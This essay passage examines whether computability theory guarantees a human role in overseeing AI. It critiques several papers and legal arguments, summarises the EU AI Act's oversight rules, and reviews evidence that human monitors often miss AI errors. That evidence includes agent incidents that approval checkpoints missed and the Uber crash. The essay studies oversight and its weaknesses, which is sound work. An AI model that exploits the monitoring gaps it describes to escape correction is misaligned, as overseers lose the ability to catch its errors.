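*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) represents human judgement as an oracle that answers yes or no at random, with a fixed probability for each question. The same oracle can represent search results or sensor readings, so it doesn't have to be a person. Its answers are independent even when the machine repeats a question, so asking again improves accuracy. If each answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority of 101 answers is right about 98 per cent of the time. People remember what they said and repeat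 their misunderstandings, so asking one reviewer 101 times would help much less.

### Missing computing power and missing information

An oracle could let a machine solve problems that no algorithm can, such as answering every halting question. There is no accepted evidence that people have this power. An oracle could also supply information that the machine lacks. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) uses oracles this way, to let a machine ask about a language and learn things that its input text doesn't contain.

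Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, each type "Book me the best flight to Rome on Friday", but Ana wants the cheapest flight and Ben wants the fastest.

| What the program does | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Books the cheapest flight | Right | Wrong |
| Books the fastest flight | Wrong | Right |
| Asks "Cheapest or fastest?" and books accordingly | Right | Right |

A program that sees only the sentence has to treat both users alike. Tossing a coin would satisfy each of them half the time. Neither a faster computer nor an oracle for the halting problem would help, because the sentence doesn't determine the right answer. Asking the user one question is enough to determine it, and a very simple program can do the rest.

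A human travel agent who received only the sentence would do no better. The example therefore supports a role for Ana and Ben, who know what they want, but not for a reviewer who has never met them.

### When a machine can learn preferences from records

Now suppose the program can also see past bookings. Ana has always chosen the cheapest flight and Ben the fastest, so the program can probably guess correctly without asking. It will still guess wrong if Ana's father has fallen ill and she needs to reach him quickly, unless her calendar or messages reveal this. Better records reduce such errors, but no theorem determines how many will remain.

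Whether the program should ask then depends on how bad a mistake would be. If its guess is right 95 per cent of the time and a wrong booking costs €200, guessing costs €10 on average. The program should ask if the time and annoyance of answering matter less to the user than losing €10. It usually shouldn't ask about background music, because a wrong choice does little harm.

Sometimes the records can't contain the answer because the person hasn't decided yet. Consent is also something a person does, not only a fact about what the person wants, so a hospital that could predict with certainty that a patient would agree to an operation would still have to ask her. Chiodo and colleagues accept that law or morality may require a human answer even where a machine could apparently give one. This requirement comes from the value we place on people's authority over their own lives, not from computability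 theory.

Practical accounts of what people must do often combine several of these reasons. *Problem Reductions at Scale* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents write code that converts one hard computational problem into another. It says that four responsibilities "must remain with humans", each for its own reason:

- Selecting which conversions to pursue, because people know what their community needs.
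- Verifying that the algorithm is correct, because this takes deep reasoning.
- Constructing standard examples, because this takes creativity and the users are the best judges.
- Authorising changes to the code, because somebody has to be responsible for security.

The April paper supported the claim about reasoning by saying that research-level mathematics remained "largely unsolved" by AI. Proofs from the following months have made that statement out of date, but they don't affect the arguments about the community's needs or about responsibility.

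### The Necessity Theorem

Also in April, McCann (2026), in *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, presented a "Necessity Theorem" about AI systems built from four kinds of component: code, memory, calls to other programs, and "reason". The reason component takes a prompt in ordinary language and returns an answer. In practice it is a call to a large language model. The theorem says that no computable function can replace it for every task. The argument is roughly this:

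1. Let C be the property of answering every factual question correctly.
2. C depends only on what a program computes, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it has C.
3. A program that could replace the reason component for every task would have C, and it could also judge whether other programs have C.
4. Step 2 rules this out, so no program can replace the component.

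McCann also argues that no algorithm could verify that the replacement program has C. Even if that were true, the program might still have C. For example, no algorithm can recognise every program that prints 0 on every input, but a program whose only instruction is "print 0" still has that property.

Rice's theorem applies only to properties that some programs have. If no program had C, a checker that always answered "no" would be right about every program, and C would be decidable. The proof therefore concludes that no program has C by using a theorem that applies only if some program does.

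A better argument that no program has C is that "Does program p halt on input x?" is a factual question, so a program that answered every factual question correctly would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. But McCann accepts that language models are computable, so the reason component doesn't have C either. If the component has to answer every question correctly, it can't do its job. If it only has to answer as well as a language model does, a computable function can do the job, because a language model is one.

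McCann therefore says that the theorem requires only an "opaque" component, one whose output the rest of the system can't predict, and nothing beyond computation. Rice's theorem doesn't establish that the component is opaque either, since it allows proofs about particular components. And because the component is a language model, even a valid version of the theorem would guarantee a place for a model, not a person. McCann checked three of the paper's five main results in Rocq, but proved this theorem only on paper.

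### Legal conclusions from the halting problem

In *AI Ethical Compliance is Undecidable*, Brennan (2023) asks whether a developer or regulator can determine in advance that an AI system will always comply with an ethical norm. He or she concludes that no algorithm can do this for all systems and inputs, though it's possible for some. This is right for a precisely defined norm. But a regulator can refuse any system that lacks adequate evidence of safety, as the Linux kernel rejects extension programs it can't verify. Brennan doesn't claim that lawyers can decide the cases that algorithms can't, and doubts that the legal system can "fill the gap".

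The theorems also need adapting before they apply to machines that act in the world. *Impossibility Results for Online Verification* (2021) points out that a robot's program differs from the programs in Rice's theorem because it keeps receiving input and always produces an action in finite time. But such restrictions don't always make a question decidable. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) considers programs that always stop within a number of steps proportional to the length of the input. Even for these, no algorithm can always tell whether some input makes the program carry out a particular instruction.

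Suppose the instruction fires a weapon. A time-limited version of HaltHarm runs a given program B for as many steps as there are characters in HaltHarm's input, then fires only if B has halted. This version always stops quickly, but some input will make it fire if and only if B eventually halts. Neither a program nor a human inspector can determine for every B whether such a firing is possible. A designer can avoid the problem by adding a lock that blocks the firing mechanism whatever the program does.

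Calderonio (2023), in *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the halting problem to argue that responsibility for what AI does must always return to a human. In outline:

1. Nobody can predict in general whether a program will halt, and a badly written one will loop forever.
2. A child who receives an impossible task can protest or give up, but an AI has no will and must continue.
3. So an AI only executes commands and never acts.
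4. So the law should attribute the results to the person who used or made it.

The second step is false, because a programmer can make any program stop after a set time. The halting theorem also doesn't distinguish executing from acting, since it doesn't deal with will. Calderonio's legal proposal may still be good. Courts would treat the human's original action as the direct cause of the outcome, so that victims don't have to reconstruct what happened inside an opaque system. The argument for this is that victims need compensation and that somebody chose to use the system.

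Joosten and Montoya García (2024) give lawyers a more cautious account in *Le Nozze di Giustizia*. They explain the halting problem but add that such limits rarely show up in practice, because engineers whose software keeps getting stuck find another approach. They expect vague laws to cause more trouble. They also oppose giving software discretionary powers, because discretion means considering each case individually, which a program applying fixed rules would not do. This last argument depends on the legal meaning of discretion rather than on computability.

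Even their example of an infeasible legal task is easier than they suggest. They imagine a law that divides a divorcing couple's property as equally as possible, and say that with 1,000 items the authorities would have to check 2^1000 divisions. Suppose the items are worth €500,000 in total and each is worth a whole number of euros. A program can go through the items one at a time and record which totals one partner could have received so far. With 1,000 items and at most 500,001 possible totals, this takes about 500 million simple steps, which a laptop can do in seconds.

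### The reasons given in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and border control, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after developers have met the Act's other requirements. Recital 73 adds that people should be able to ensure that a system works as intended and deal with its effects throughout its life.

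The recital also explains a stricter rule for systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. A wrong match can have serious consequences for the person, so in most cases at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Neither the article nor the recital appeals to undecidability or says that no machine could do the checking.

These requirements don't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys.

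Legislators chose to create this human role, have already delayed it and could repeal it, which they could not do if a theorem guaranteed it. They could also keep it even if machines became better at finding errors, because people may want a human to answer for decisions about their lives.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. Nominal human involvement may not satisfy it. Chiodo and colleagues discuss a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which a human formally had the final decision but the courts treated the automated score as decisive.

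### How well human overseers catch errors

*Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) identifies two functions of a person in the loop, correcting the system's mistakes and being accountable for them. A person can correct a mistake only if they notice it in time, and recent evidence gives reason to doubt that people reliably do.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examined 695 documented incidents involving AI agents in real use. Some were failures that an approval checkpoint would have missed. All twelve types of failure occurred with both more and less autonomous agents, though the failures differed in form and reach. What users could see, stop or undo depended on the agent's setup as well as the model. A collection of incidents leaves out errors that people quietly caught, so it can't show what share of errors people catch. It does show that requiring approval is not a dependable safeguard by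 itself.

One problem is boredom. According to an article in Harvard's JOLT Digest, operators stop paying attention when a system is usually right, so they are least ready when it fails. A reviewer who checks 200 decisions a day from a system that makes one mistake in 10,000 will see an error about once every 50 working days. Making the system more reliable worsens the problem because errors become even rarer.

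A fatal crash in March 2018 shows how little a human monitor may be able to do. An Uber test car had been driving itself for 19 minutes while an employee sat at the wheel, ready to take over. Chiodo and colleagues give the sequence from the accident investigation:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds | The driver was looking down, allegedly at a phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The car detected a pedestrian crossing the road, then repeatedly misclassified her |
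| 1.5 seconds | The car first predicted a collision |
| 0.2 seconds | The car gave the driver its first warning |
| 0.02 seconds | The driver took the wheel |

An attentive driver might have seen the pedestrian without a warning, but the warning came too late for anyone to use. Chiodo and colleagues sort such failures into five categories: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. The Uber crash involved all five. Prosecutors nevertheless charged the driver, not the company. Scholars call someone in this position a "moral crumple zone" because the person absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system.

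*Humans in the Loop*, a law review article, warns policymakers against adding a person whenever an algorithm seems to lack some ability. It calls this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A person and a machine working together create problems that neither has alone, so a person's general strengths don't guarantee a better result.

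Chiodo and colleagues think more interaction would help, since each query a machine sends to a person reveals something about what the machine is doing. But more interaction also makes responsibility harder to assign. It's clear what a person decided if they only approved the final output, but after fifty exchanges it may be impossible to tell whose contribution caused the harm.

They suggest that courts could learn from British asbestos cases. Some workers had developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could tell whose fibres had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure. Parliament reversed that rule for mesothelioma within months, so that a victim could recover full damages from any one employer. Legislators could make either choice for harm caused by a person and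 an AI system together.
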